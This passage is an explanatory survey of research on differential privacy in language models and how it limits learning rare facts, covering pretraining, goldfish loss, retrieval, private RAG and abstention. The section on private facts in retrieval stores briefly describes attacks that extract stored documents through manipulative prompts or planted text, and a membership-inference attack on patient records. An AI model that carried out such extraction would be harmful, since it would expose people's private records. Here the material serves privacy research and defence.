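### Why more records help, and which facts they help

More records help because the noise has to hide only one record, however many there are. If a developer doubles both the number of records and the batch size, each record still has the same chance of entering a given batch, so the same guarantee requires the same total noise. That noise is spread over twice as many gradients, which halves the noise-batch ratio. Adding records without enlarging the batch helps much less, because the noise in each step must still hide any record in the batch and so can't shrink much.

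This is good for average loss, but it does little for a fact whose number of mentions stays the same. The earlier estimate for VaultGemma, that about 48 sequences must state a fact before their combined signal equals the noise, can be written as a formula. If N is the number of records and ρ the noise-batch ratio, the required number of mentions is

$$k = \frac{\rho\,N}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

Doubling the records and the batch size halves ρ and doubles N, so k is still 48. Common patterns benefit because their mentions increase with the data. Facts about a chemist with 40 pages benefit only if the new data includes more pages about the chemist.

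Larger batches of the same data do lower k, because ρ falls while N stays the same. But the privacy guarantee also limits how far k can fall. With plain Gaussian noise that satisfies VaultGemma's privacy budget, one record can shift the result by at most 0.33 standard deviations, so it takes at least three records to match the noise. Reaching that limit would require using the whole dataset in every step, which would take about 24,500 times VaultGemma's computation for the same number of steps. These figures are optimistic because they assume that each sequence's gradient goes entirely toward the one fact.

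Developers therefore can't use scaling laws for loss to predict how many rare facts a private model will know. Google used a refined version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, and *VaultGemma* reports that the predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss. But the prediction didn't cover the model's score on trivia questions, which was 11%. In the experiments with 4-bit training, too, there was a clear delay in learning rare facts even though loss was nearly equal.

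### Pretraining on public text

Many researchers avoid most of the accuracy loss by pretraining on public data and applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. They reason that grammar and general knowledge aren't secret, so a model can learn them without using any of the privacy budget. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives an example from ImageNet. The best private model trained on ImageNet alone reached 39% accuracy with a fairly weak privacy guarantee (ε = 8). A model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 87% with a stronger guarantee (ε = 1), about the same as a non-private model trained only on ImageNet.

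But like the VaultGemma team, they object to calling such models private, because the pretraining data gets no protection and much of it is personal. For example, GPT-2 can complete the phone number of a man they call Peter W. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1, the model could still give out his number without violating the company's privacy guarantee. GPT-2's training data also included a transcript of a long private chat about sensitive political topics, whose participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded it.

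Tramèr and colleagues reject the argument that the harm comes from whoever published the information and not from whoever trained a model on it, because a model spreads the information much further. They compare this to doxing, which harms people even when it only gathers details that were already public but hard to find. They also doubt that companies could solve the problem by explaining the guarantee better, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy without having to learn which of their data counts as public.

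Tramèr and colleagues question whether the results of public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning would carry over to sensitive data. Researchers often test the method on images or text much like the pretraining data. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, gets 96% on the CIFAR-10 test without training on any CIFAR-10 images, which amounts to perfect privacy for that dataset but shows little about learning something new in private. The chest X-ray results of Berrada and colleagues are more encouraging, since private fine-tuning came close to non-private accuracy. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that the study didn't include a private model trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the public pretraining contributed.

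Public pretraining helps a model learn rare facts by leaving web data unprotected. The model can learn the chemist's birthplace from the department history as well as any other model can, but it can also learn the phone number from the forum, and private fine-tuning probably won't erase either one. Rare facts in the sensitive data are harder to learn, since GPT-J learned much less from new articles when the fine-tuning was private. Because the method protects facts according to their source, it suits a hospital whose records are all confidential but doesn't protect people whose details are on the web.

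Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining only on curated sources, such as Wikipedia, or on text whose owners have agreed to its use. They leave open whether this would bring similar benefits. Restricting the data this way would exclude the forum post, but probably also the department history.

### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Selective differential privacy keeps the mathematical guarantee but applies it only to passages marked as sensitive. The ordinary definition compares two datasets that differ by a whole record, while the selective version compares datasets that differ only in the marked parts of one record. The model can learn everything else without that restriction. A developer might first train on text with the sensitive parts removed and then train privately on the complete text. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen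 and colleagues, 2024) mentions this approach as a way to make private training more practical.

If the software marked private details perfectly, the phone number would get the full guarantee, and the model could learn the chemist's birthplace as if there were no privacy protection. In practice, software will miss many private details that have no recognizable format, and those details won't get the guarantee. It may also mark every birthplace as personal data, which would make the chemist's as hard to learn as before. A test of factual recall would therefore have to report both what the software missed and what it marked unnecessarily.

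Another approach tries to direct memorized text into a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. This doesn't provide the guarantee that differential privacy does, because some of the information may remain in the other parameters. Deletion could also remove useful facts. A model can learn a singleton only by memorizing the example that contains it, so a method that isolated every memorized example would delete a person's birthplace along with their phone number. The two kinds of parameters may also be difficult to separate, given the earlier finding that models recall memorized answers partly through the steps they use to reason.

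### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The *goldfish loss* of Hans and colleagues is a much simpler change to training. The model reads every token of a passage, but the algorithm leaves some of them out when it calculates the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) .$$

Here Gᵢ is 0 for a token that is left out and 1 for a token that is kept, and |G| is the number of tokens kept. The model is not trained to predict the omitted tokens in that passage, so it has to guess them when it tries to recite the passage. After a wrong guess, its output usually diverges from the original. The method chooses which tokens to omit by a fixed calculation on the words just before them, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps. If the gaps differed between copies, the model would eventually learn all the tokens.

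Small gaps in memorization have a large effect on long passages. If a model gives each memorized token a probability of 99.9%, it will reproduce 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If a third of the tokens are not memorized, and the model gives each of those a probability of 95%, the success rate falls to about 1%. Over 16 tokens, the success rate falls only from 98% to 75%.

In their harshest test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 word for word with ordinary training and none when a quarter of the tokens were left out. Xu and colleagues later found that leaving out only 2% was enough to prevent long verbatim copying in models of up to 8 billion parameters, even after 128 exposures. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained with that setting on 15 trillion tokens.

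Hans and colleagues state that the method "comes with no guarantees". When a quarter of the tokens were left out, an attacker could still identify 88.5% of the repeated training documents while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 others. The model also retained much of the passages' meaning. Its continuations scored 75% on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that had never seen the passages.

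This suggests that goldfish training preserves far more knowledge than differential privacy does. Models trained with it did about as well on general benchmarks as ordinary models. With a quarter of the tokens left out, however, they needed a third more text to reach the same loss. None of these results measures recall of facts by how often they appear, but the effect can be roughly estimated. If the birthplace is a single token on a single page, there is a 25% chance that the model never practises it. A ten-digit phone number with one token per digit has a 94% chance of losing at least one digit. This gives some protection, but typically only two or three digits are missing, which leaves 100 to 1,000 numbers to try. At the 2% setting, the model would practise the complete phone number 82% of the time.

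Goldfish training helps prevent a model from copying long passages, but it does little to stop the model from revealing short details. Because a chemist's birthplace and a phone number are both short, the training barely affects whether the model can recall the birthplace or reveal the number.

### Removing the most exposed records

A developer might instead test which records a model leaks, remove those and train again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tried this with image classifiers trained on the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. They attacked the models to identify which pictures they had been trained on, allowing one false alarm in 10,000. The attack identified 1.5% of the training pictures, but only 0.1% when the 5,000 most exposed pictures were left out of the count. Removing those pictures should therefore have cut the rate about 15-fold. But when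 the researchers retrained without them, the attack identified 0.6% of the rest.

Removing one layer of exposed examples reveals another, which is called the onion effect. Having less data did not cause it, since removing 5,000 random pictures left the attack's success almost unchanged. Random variation and duplicate pictures were also ruled out. The likely explanation is that a picture is unusual only relative to the others, so once the strangest pictures are gone, some that had seemed fairly ordinary become the outliers.

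In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted once each. They then removed every address that the model revealed and fine-tuned it again from the start. The new model revealed addresses that the first one had not, and it took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more. Retraining on the unchanged data exposed fewer new addresses, so chance doesn't explain the result.

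Adding training data can also expose people. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of email addresses, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Addresses from the first tenth of the data became up to about seven times as easy to extract once they included the other nine tenths. Some addresses became extractable only later in training, after the model had seen text with similar names. Of 177 such cases, all but 10 disappeared when the researchers removed the overlapping text.

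A record's exposure therefore depends on the other records, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about the next. This is a serious problem for any method that protects only the records that look risky today. Differential privacy avoids it because its limit on each protected record's influence holds whatever else is in the data. But it also applies the same limit to records that would never have leaked, including most pages with rare public facts.

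### Rewriting a rare page

Having another model rewrite the department history 50 times doesn't raise the limit on what a model trained with differential privacy can learn from that page, even though paraphrases make it much easier for a non-private model to use what it has read. The privacy guarantee compares training with the page to training without it, and none of the paraphrases would exist without the page. All 50 therefore belong to one record and must share its privacy budget.

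Counting each paraphrase as a separate record would only hide the loss of privacy, because the group rule adds up the ε of all the versions.

Google's work on its phone keyboard shows what repeated use of one record costs. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, treat all the data from one device as a unit. For one English typing model, their older system could use a device's data up to eight times in 5,000 rounds and would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 to meet their privacy target. A new system used each device at most three times, with longer gaps between uses, and met the same target with 5.16. (The study measured typing, so it offers no evidence about factual recall.)

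Paraphrases can still be useful when they share a single privacy budget. McKenna and colleagues note that their scaling laws also apply when each protected record comes in several rewritten versions. Training could use a different version each time it samples the record, without any additional privacy loss. VaultGemma would need about four versions of each sequence, since each sequence entered about four batches. This might help with facts that are already close to the threshold, by making the little that the model learns easier to use, but it can't help with a singleton.

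Paraphrasing gives its full benefit only if the developer leaves the page outside the privacy guarantee. A developer who is confident that the department history is public could train on it normally, with as many paraphrases as necessary. But someone would have to make that judgment for every such page, and the pages that most need it are obscure ones that nobody has checked.

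## Can retrieval supply the rare facts?

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the chemist's birthplace doesn't have to be in the model's parameters. RAG keeps documents in a searchable store and gives the model the relevant passages when a question arrives. A single page that states the birthplace is then enough, since the model only has to read it.

### How retrieval works

The developer splits a collection of documents into passages and builds an index of them. When someone asks where the chemist was born, a program called the retriever scores the passages for relevance. Some retrievers count shared words and give more weight to rare ones, such as an unusual surname. Others turn the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The system puts the few highest-scoring passages into the prompt with the question,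 and the model uses both to write its answer.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether retrieval weakens the link between a fact's frequency in the training data and a model's accuracy. They first gave GPT-Neo models, which are open models with up to 20 billion parameters, a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts, and the models did better on questions with fewer relevant documents, reversing the usual trend. The researchers then had a word-matching retriever choose three Wikipedia paragraphs per question. This still improved accuracy at every frequency, and rare facts were no longer a particular weakness. A mild dependence on frequency remained because the retriever did slightly worse on facts with few relevant documents. Mallen and colleagues (2022), who used an entity's popularity on Wikipedia as a stand-in for its frequency, also found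 that retrieval helped most with little-known entities.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same benefit. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA questions about little-known entities. The models answered 16% to 27% of the questions correctly on their own, and 54% to 59% when the prompt included a database's entries about the entity. The smallest model with the entries answered twice as many questions correctly as the largest model without them.

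### Models that keep facts outside their parameters

Ordinary retrieval gives a model extra information but doesn't remove what it has memorized, so a phone number stored in the parameters stays there. Three recent systems try to keep facts out of the parameters by training the model to look them up.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* and later renamed it limited memory language models (LMLM). They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model to mark them throughout a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. Each fact became a database entry with a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769. In the training text, a lookup and its result come just before the fact. Training leaves the looked-up value out of the loss,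 so the model learns to request the value and copy it instead of predicting it unaided. The goldfish loss also leaves out tokens, but it chooses them regardless of whether they state a fact.

In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written query with a search vector taken from the model's internal activity. (This is Yair Feldman, not the Feldman who proved the memorization theorem.) When the model produces a special marker, the system uses the vector from that point to find the closest stored phrase and inserts it into the text. The model then continues from there. An entry can be any phrase, so the store can hold facts that don't fit the subject-relation-value format. Wikipedia alone gave about 240 million entries.

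Crespin and colleagues started from existing Qwen3 models and YAGO, a ready-made database of 109 million facts. They used GPT-5 mini to write about 37,000 paragraphs from database entries, including the lookups, and fine-tuned the models on these paragraphs. Their system, KARLA, gives each relation its own token, so the model can't look up a relation that the database lacks.

The table compares each system with a baseline. For LMLM and Co-LMLM, the baseline is a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way on the same text. For KARLA, it is the original Qwen3 model.

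| System | Parameters | Test | Baseline | With lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | 382 million | FactScore, biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 360 million | FactScore, biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM | 360 million | PopQA, little-known entities | 18.9 | 50.6 |
| KARLA | 8 billion | FactScore, biographies | 26.4 | 57.3 |
| KARLA | 8 billion | PopQA, little-known entities | 27.3 | 80.6 |

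The studies used different prompts and stores, so the rows are not a ranking of the systems. Crespin and colleagues also replaced ambiguous names in PopQA with exact Wikipedia titles, which makes lookup easier.

Ordinary retrieval is harder to beat. When Feldman and colleagues gave their 360-million-parameter baseline four retrieved Wikipedia passages, it scored 42.5% on TriviaQA, against 36.9% for Co-LMLM, and 33.9% on PopQA, against 50.6%. Combining the two methods gave 48.8% on TriviaQA and 51.8% on PopQA. In Crespin and colleagues' table, KARLA clearly beats ordinary retrieval on PopQA but scores slightly lower on biographies at three of the four model sizes, although they write that it beats ordinary retrieval on both tests.

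Models that keep facts in an external store seem to lose little general ability. On five tests of common sense and elementary science, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and its baseline 55.0% when both were trained on web text. When both were trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored about one point lower. Zhao and colleagues also found no loss on similar tests. KARLA, however, was worse at predicting plain text. At 8 billion parameters, its perplexity was 7.06, compared with 5.77 for the same model fine-tuned on the paragraphs without lookups.

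Looking facts up also scales better than memorizing them. Crespin and colleagues cite theoretical work by Houliston and colleagues (2025) which suggests that lookup beats memorization when a model's storage is limited. In their own experiments, KARLA could hardly form a correct query when its training data had 100 or fewer examples per relation, but it did well with 1,000. The number of examples it needs therefore grows with the number of relations, of which it learned 99, and not with the millions of facts. A model that has seen "place of birth" a thousand times can look up the birthplace of a chemist it has never seen. For rare facts, this matters more than saving storage space, because models usually get these facts wrong after seeing them too few times in training.

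### Do the facts really stay out?

Feldman and colleagues tested what their model had memorized by blocking its lookups. Its TriviaQA score fell from 36.9% to 9.2%, about half the ordinary baseline's score. Some of that drop may come from forcing the model to write in a way it wasn't trained to. On the little-known entities in PopQA, it scored 17.3% without lookups, compared with 18.9% for the baseline. An ordinary model of this size had evidently learned few of those facts.

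Leaving values out of the loss does not give a guarantee like that of differential privacy. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, the software that marks facts for Co-LMLM missed 19 of 723 facts. The model would train on the missed facts as usual, and the software may miss more in forum posts, which are much less orderly.

The facts it does catch go into the store. If the training text includes the forum post, the phone number becomes an entry that the system can give to anyone who asks, but the developer can delete it. Zhao and colleagues tried this with invented authors by deleting the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test then found no significant difference between their model's answers about those authors and the answers of a model that had never trained on them. The deletion needed no retraining and left the model's other abilities intact, though the test doesn't prove that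 nothing remained.

Errors are also easy to correct in a system like KARLA, because somebody would only have to edit one entry. By contrast, OpenAI told noyb that it could block a wrong date of birth but could not correct it.

### When the passage is missing, wrong or ignored

Retrieval fails if the store has no relevant entry. Crespin and colleagues made 10% of lookups fail during training to teach the model to fall back on its own memory. When they made every lookup fail, KARLA's PopQA score dropped to between 18% and 27%, about the same as the original models. A model that relies on memory for a rare fact is mostly guessing, so when the entry is missing, it will hallucinate again unless it declines to answer.

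A wrong passage can be worse, because the model usually bases its answer on it. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's PopQA answers and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the system retrieved something that didn't contain the answer. In 12, the model never issued the right query, and in one, it misused a correct result. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, it retrieved a cinematographer's name and then described a photographic magazine. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about a novel called *Rage*, which shares its title with at least four other books. A question about a minor chemist with a common name would be ambiguous in the same way.

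Models sometimes ignore a correct passage when it contradicts what they remember. Crespin and colleagues tested this by giving 400 entities the facts of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population, and counting answers as correct if they matched the altered database. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the altered facts in its prompt answered 87% of questions correctly, and KARLA answered 96%. With the facts in the prompt, accuracy was 89% on the least popular quarter of entities but 78% on the most popular. Models therefore seem to ignore passages mainly when the subject is well known, which matters least for rare facts. A privately trained model remembers less, so it might ignore passages even less often.

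### A privately trained model with a public index

For rare public facts, a developer could train the model privately and let it search an index of public text. The privacy guarantee would still cover the parameters, because the index doesn't affect training. The model could get the chemist's birthplace from the department history without having learned it.

The studies described here tested only models with ordinary training, so their evidence on combining retrieval with private training is indirect. A model has to understand a passage to use it, and VaultGemma may be weak at this. On BoolQ, where the passage is in the prompt, it did no better than always answering "yes" would.

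The baseline model of Feldman and colleagues is a more hopeful comparison. It has 360 million parameters and scored 69% on everyday physical tasks (PIQA) and 47% on HellaSwag, while VaultGemma scored 68% and 39%. The test conditions differed, but the two models are roughly comparable. Retrieved passages raised the baseline's TriviaQA score from 18.6% to 42.5%, so a fairly weak model can gain a lot from retrieval. Anyone could run the same test on VaultGemma, since its parameters and Wikipedia are both public.

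Training a private model to look facts up should also be feasible, because lookups are a common pattern and a model can still learn common patterns despite the noise added during training. A developer could fine-tune VaultGemma on paragraphs from a public database, as Crespin and colleagues did with Qwen3, without using any of the privacy budget. The guarantee for the original training data holds whatever happens to the finished model, provided nobody uses that data again.

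Somebody still has to decide what goes into the index. A search engine covering the whole web would find the forum post as easily as the department history. An index limited to curated sources would probably leave out both, just as curated training data would. But a mistake in an index is much easier to reverse than a mistake in training.

### Private facts in the store

Retrieval moves the risk of leaking rare private facts from the model's parameters to the document store, and may increase it. A small model would probably never have learned a phone number from one message, but a retriever can put the exact message into the prompt. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of private retrieval, lists attacks that reconstruct stored documents through manipulative prompts or planted text.

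A system can reveal that it holds a document without revealing the document's text. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) calls this document-level membership inference. It matters when, for instance, a record's presence in a clinic's store shows that somebody was a patient there. In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried such an attack on a store of about 200,000 patient-doctor conversations. They asked 30 questions about each target conversation and took accurate answers as a sign that the store contained it. The attack worked weakly, with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

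One remedy is access control, which shows a record only to people entitled to see it. The system has to check permissions before it adds records to the prompt, because a user may be able to get the model to reveal anything the prompt contains. Access control needs no noise, so a doctor who asks about a patient's allergy can get the exact answer from a single record. It suits private messages and medical files, where somebody can usually say who may read what. It doesn't help when a hospital wants to answer the public's questions using what it has learned from all its patients, because the public may not see any of their records.

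### Combining noisy answers from many documents

Differentially private retrieval is meant for that second case. It lets anyone ask questions but limits how much a single document can affect the answer. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, do this by voting:

1. The system retrieves the 30 to 50 most relevant documents and gives one each, at random, to separate runs of the same model, called voters.
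2. Each voter reads the question, its document and the answer so far, and proposes the next token.
3. The model also proposes a token without any document. If a noisy count shows that at least about half the voters agree with it, the system outputs that token.
4. Otherwise, the system adds noise to the vote counts and outputs the apparent winner, which uses up part of the privacy budget.
5. The process repeats until the answer is complete or the budget runs out.

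Replacing one document changes at most one vote, and the noise hides a change that small. The third step saves privacy budget on words that need no private information. A simpler version without this step could run out of budget after "The Great Gatsby is a", just before "novel", the word needed to answer the question.

With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the full method answered 57% of TriviaQA questions correctly at ε = 10 per answer, compared with 49% for the simpler version. At ε = 40 it reached 61%. Across models and datasets, it beat the same model without retrieval mostly at ε of 10 or more. But Koga and colleagues had removed every question with fewer than 20 relevant documents because, they wrote, "DP algorithms will likely fail" on them. These scores therefore don't measure how well the method works on rare facts.

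In *RAG with Differential Privacy*, Grislain (2024) combines the voters' probabilities for every possible next token instead of counting one vote from each. The method also adds noise to the relevance cutoff, because otherwise removing one document can change which others the system selects. Grislain tested it on about 5,000 artificial medical records with invented diseases, so the model couldn't already know the answers. At ε of about 5, accuracy became reasonable once at least 100 documents held similar information. Grislain says the method will, by design, "censor every knowledge that is too specific about one individual".

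In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the model drafts an answer from each document. The system then privately selects words that many drafts share, and the model writes the final answer from these keywords alone. According to Zhang, this works better than answering without retrieval once ε reaches about 2. However, the selection step will probably miss a rare fact, such as a birthplace that appears in only one draft.

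The chance of giving an answer held in only one record has the same ceiling as in private training, e^ε·p + δ. At Grislain's ε of 5, one record can raise the chance of a correct birthday from 0.27% to at most 41%. At ε = 10, the ceiling for a birthday exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. These privacy budgets are much looser than VaultGemma's, yet the methods still need dozens of documents, because one vote out of 50 rarely wins. For a ten-digit phone number, δ matters more than ε. Koga and colleagues set δ at 10⁻⁴, which by itself allows a leak once in 10,000 answers.

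### Paying for more than one question

A training run uses its privacy budget once, however many questions people later ask. The voting method reads the private documents again for each answer, which uses more of the budget. Zhang, who also worked on the systems of Koga and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, points out that T answers at ε each add up to Tε. A hundred answers at ε = 10 therefore total 1,000, which gives no protection. Even for the phone number, the ceiling is about 5% after two answers at ε = 10, and after three there is no ceiling.

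Wu and colleagues reduced this privacy loss by giving each document its own privacy budget. Each question uses up the budgets of only the documents that pass a relevance cutoff, and the system stops using a document once its budget is gone. In their main experiments, the system could use each document for only one question. It answered 100 questions at a total ε of 10 and usually did better than the same models without retrieval.

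The method works well when different questions need different documents. If many people ask about the same thing, the documents they need soon disappear. Zhang estimates that a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of surviving about 70 questions, while one relevant to a quarter of questions lasts fewer than three. Wu and colleagues suggest storing answers and reusing them when a question is repeated, which causes no further privacy loss. This helps only if the first answer was right.

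A developer can also generate a synthetic, differentially private copy of the whole collection and search only that. Generating the copy uses privacy budget once, and answering questions from it uses no more. However, later answers cannot include any detail the copy lacks. The synthetic-copy method described earlier failed on diseases with 30 documents or fewer.

All of these budgets apply to each document rather than to each person. Zhang calculates that if a patient has 20 records in the store, a document-level ε of 10 guarantees that patient only an ε of 200.

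Differentially private retrieval also can't show its sources. If a document isn't in the store, the system has zero chance of displaying it. Adding the document can raise that chance to at most e^ε times zero plus δ, which is δ however large ε is. A reader who doubts the chemist's birthplace therefore can't open the department history and check, as they could with a public index.

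## Can the model say that it does not know?

A privately trained model that never learned where the chemist was born can decline to answer instead of naming the wrong town. This doesn't supply the birthplace, but it signals to the reader, or to a retrieval system, that the answer has to come from elsewhere. Declining to answer doesn't protect privacy by itself, because an ordinary model that declines to give out a phone number may still have the number in its parameters.

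### Coverage and error

A model that may decline to answer can be evaluated by its *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, and its error rate, the share of those answers that are wrong. In *selective prediction*, the system computes a confidence score for each answer and gives the answer only if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate if answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct.

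Suppose two models are given 1,000 trivia questions. If they answered everything, the non-private one would get 400 right and the private one 110, which are roughly the TriviaQA scores of Gemma 3 1B and VaultGemma. Suppose also that both are equally good at abstaining, so that each declines 80% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right (these two rates are made up).

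| | Non-private | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 360 | 99 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 178 |
| Declined | 520 | 723 |
| Coverage | 48% | 28% |
| Error among answered questions | 25% | 64% |

Abstention removes four fifths of the wrong answers for both models, but most of the private model's remaining answers are wrong because it started with eight wrong answers for every right one. To bring its error rate down to 25%, it would have to decline about 96% of the questions it would get wrong, and its coverage would drop to 13%. A private model must therefore identify the questions it would get wrong more accurately than a non-private model does to be equally reliable when it answers.

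### Why models guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that declining is therefore never the best choice, since any guess, even a random birthday, has some chance of earning the point. In the example, abstaining lowers the private model's score from 110 to 99, although it removes 712 errors. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false claims.

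They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charging t/(1−t) points for each error. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} ,$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which seems to be a slip.) A model that is right three times out of four then gains three points and loses three, so it breaks even.

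At that target, the non-private model in the example would score −1,400 if it answered everything and 0 if it abstained as in the table. The private model would score −2,560 and −435 in the same two cases. A model that declined every question would also score 0, which is better than the private model's score in either case.

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the target in their instructions, as some school exams state their penalties. They argue that a separate hallucination test won't change much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive either, because benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

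The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual test called AA-Omniscience and reports how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. A low rate would not be enough to show that a private model's answers are reliable, because the rate only measures willingness to guess. Both models in the example would have a rate of about 20%, even though one is wrong in a quarter of its answers and the other in nearly two thirds.

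### Teaching a model to decline

Developers can build a similar penalty into training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a higher reward. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an amount r that they varied. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, so r sets a confidence target. At r = −0.5 the target is 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing among four options. After training at that setting, neither of their two models abstained on four-option medical questions.

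At r = 0.3, where the target is 65%, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of the questions, and its error among answered questions fell from 32.5% to about 18%. But its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0% of the questions, nearly as large a drop as in its wrong answers. A smaller Granite model declined every question at the same setting. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these percentages are rough.

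The reward alone didn't teach abstention on open-ended mathematics problems because the Granite model almost never said "I don't know", which left the algorithm with hardly any examples to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained the model on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". The model then declined 39% of the problems, but 43% of its remaining answers were wrong. The version that had learned to answer everything was wrong only 34% of the time, which suggests that the abstaining model often declined problems it could have answered correctly.

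A model may have a usable warning signal that it doesn't act on. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones either had no definite answer or came with a passage that didn't contain the answer. Just before each model's first word, they measured how far its score for the most likely word to begin an answer exceeded its score for the most likely word to begin a refusal. This margin was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Even so, it favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

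The decision to answer or decline was traced to about 5% of each model's components. Those in earlier layers favor answering, and those in later layers counteract them, often too weakly. A small classifier that read these components directly made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, and wrongly declined 2.5 times less often. It also worked on benchmarks it hadn't been trained on.

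Most of these questions can't be answered from what the model was given, whereas the chemist's birthplace has an answer that the model failed to learn. A missing fact of this kind may be harder to detect. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that traces some hallucinations to misfires in the circuits that models use to recognize names. Private training could make such misfires more common, since a name can appear in hundreds of records while each detail about the person appears in only a few. The model would then recognize the chemist without knowing the birthplace. This is a guess, because none of these models was trained privately.

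Another approach is to ask the same question several times and withhold the answer if the responses disagree. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a filter that combined this check with two others. The filter let through 70% of the false answers that two OpenAI models gave when their sources conflicted, because the models made the same mistake each time. The test included only ten such questions, but the weakness matters here because the privately trained GPT-J models often repeated their false claims too.

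### Are private models overconfident?

Abstention depends on the confidence score, which private training can distort. In *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Bu, Wang and Long (2021) observe that privately trained classifiers are often overconfident and link this to per-example gradient clipping. *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (2021) also reports worse calibration under DP-SGD than under ordinary training.

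*A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) has the most thorough comparison, covering four text tasks and three image tasks at ε = 8. Its private classifiers started from pretrained models, so they were fairly accurate. The paper reports *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A classifier that is always 90% confident and right 75% of the time has a calibration error of 15 points.

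| Task | Private | Private, temperature scaling | Private, Platt scaling | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 16.6 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 14.9 | 9.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Food101 (photos of dishes) | 15.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos of objects) | 9.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 7.9 |

The private classifiers had larger calibration errors than the non-private ones on all seven tasks, and on MNLI they gave nearly every prediction a confidence close to 100%. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues stopped non-private training early to match the private model's accuracy, so lower accuracy doesn't explain it. Clipping seems to be the main cause, because calibration error fell sharply when they removed the clipping but kept the noise.

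A plausible reason is that confident mistakes produce large gradients, which in ordinary training lower the model's confidence. Clipping shrinks these gradients but leaves the many small ones that raise confidence unchanged.

A simple repair, *temperature scaling*, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number, chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on separate data. Platt scaling also fits a separate adjustment for each class. Zhang and colleagues report an average 3.1-fold reduction in calibration error. Based on their published results, the reduction is about 2.3-fold for temperature scaling and 3.9-fold for Platt scaling. Both did better than the remedies in the two 2021 papers. The Langevin method even had larger errors than plain DP-SGD on all seven tasks.

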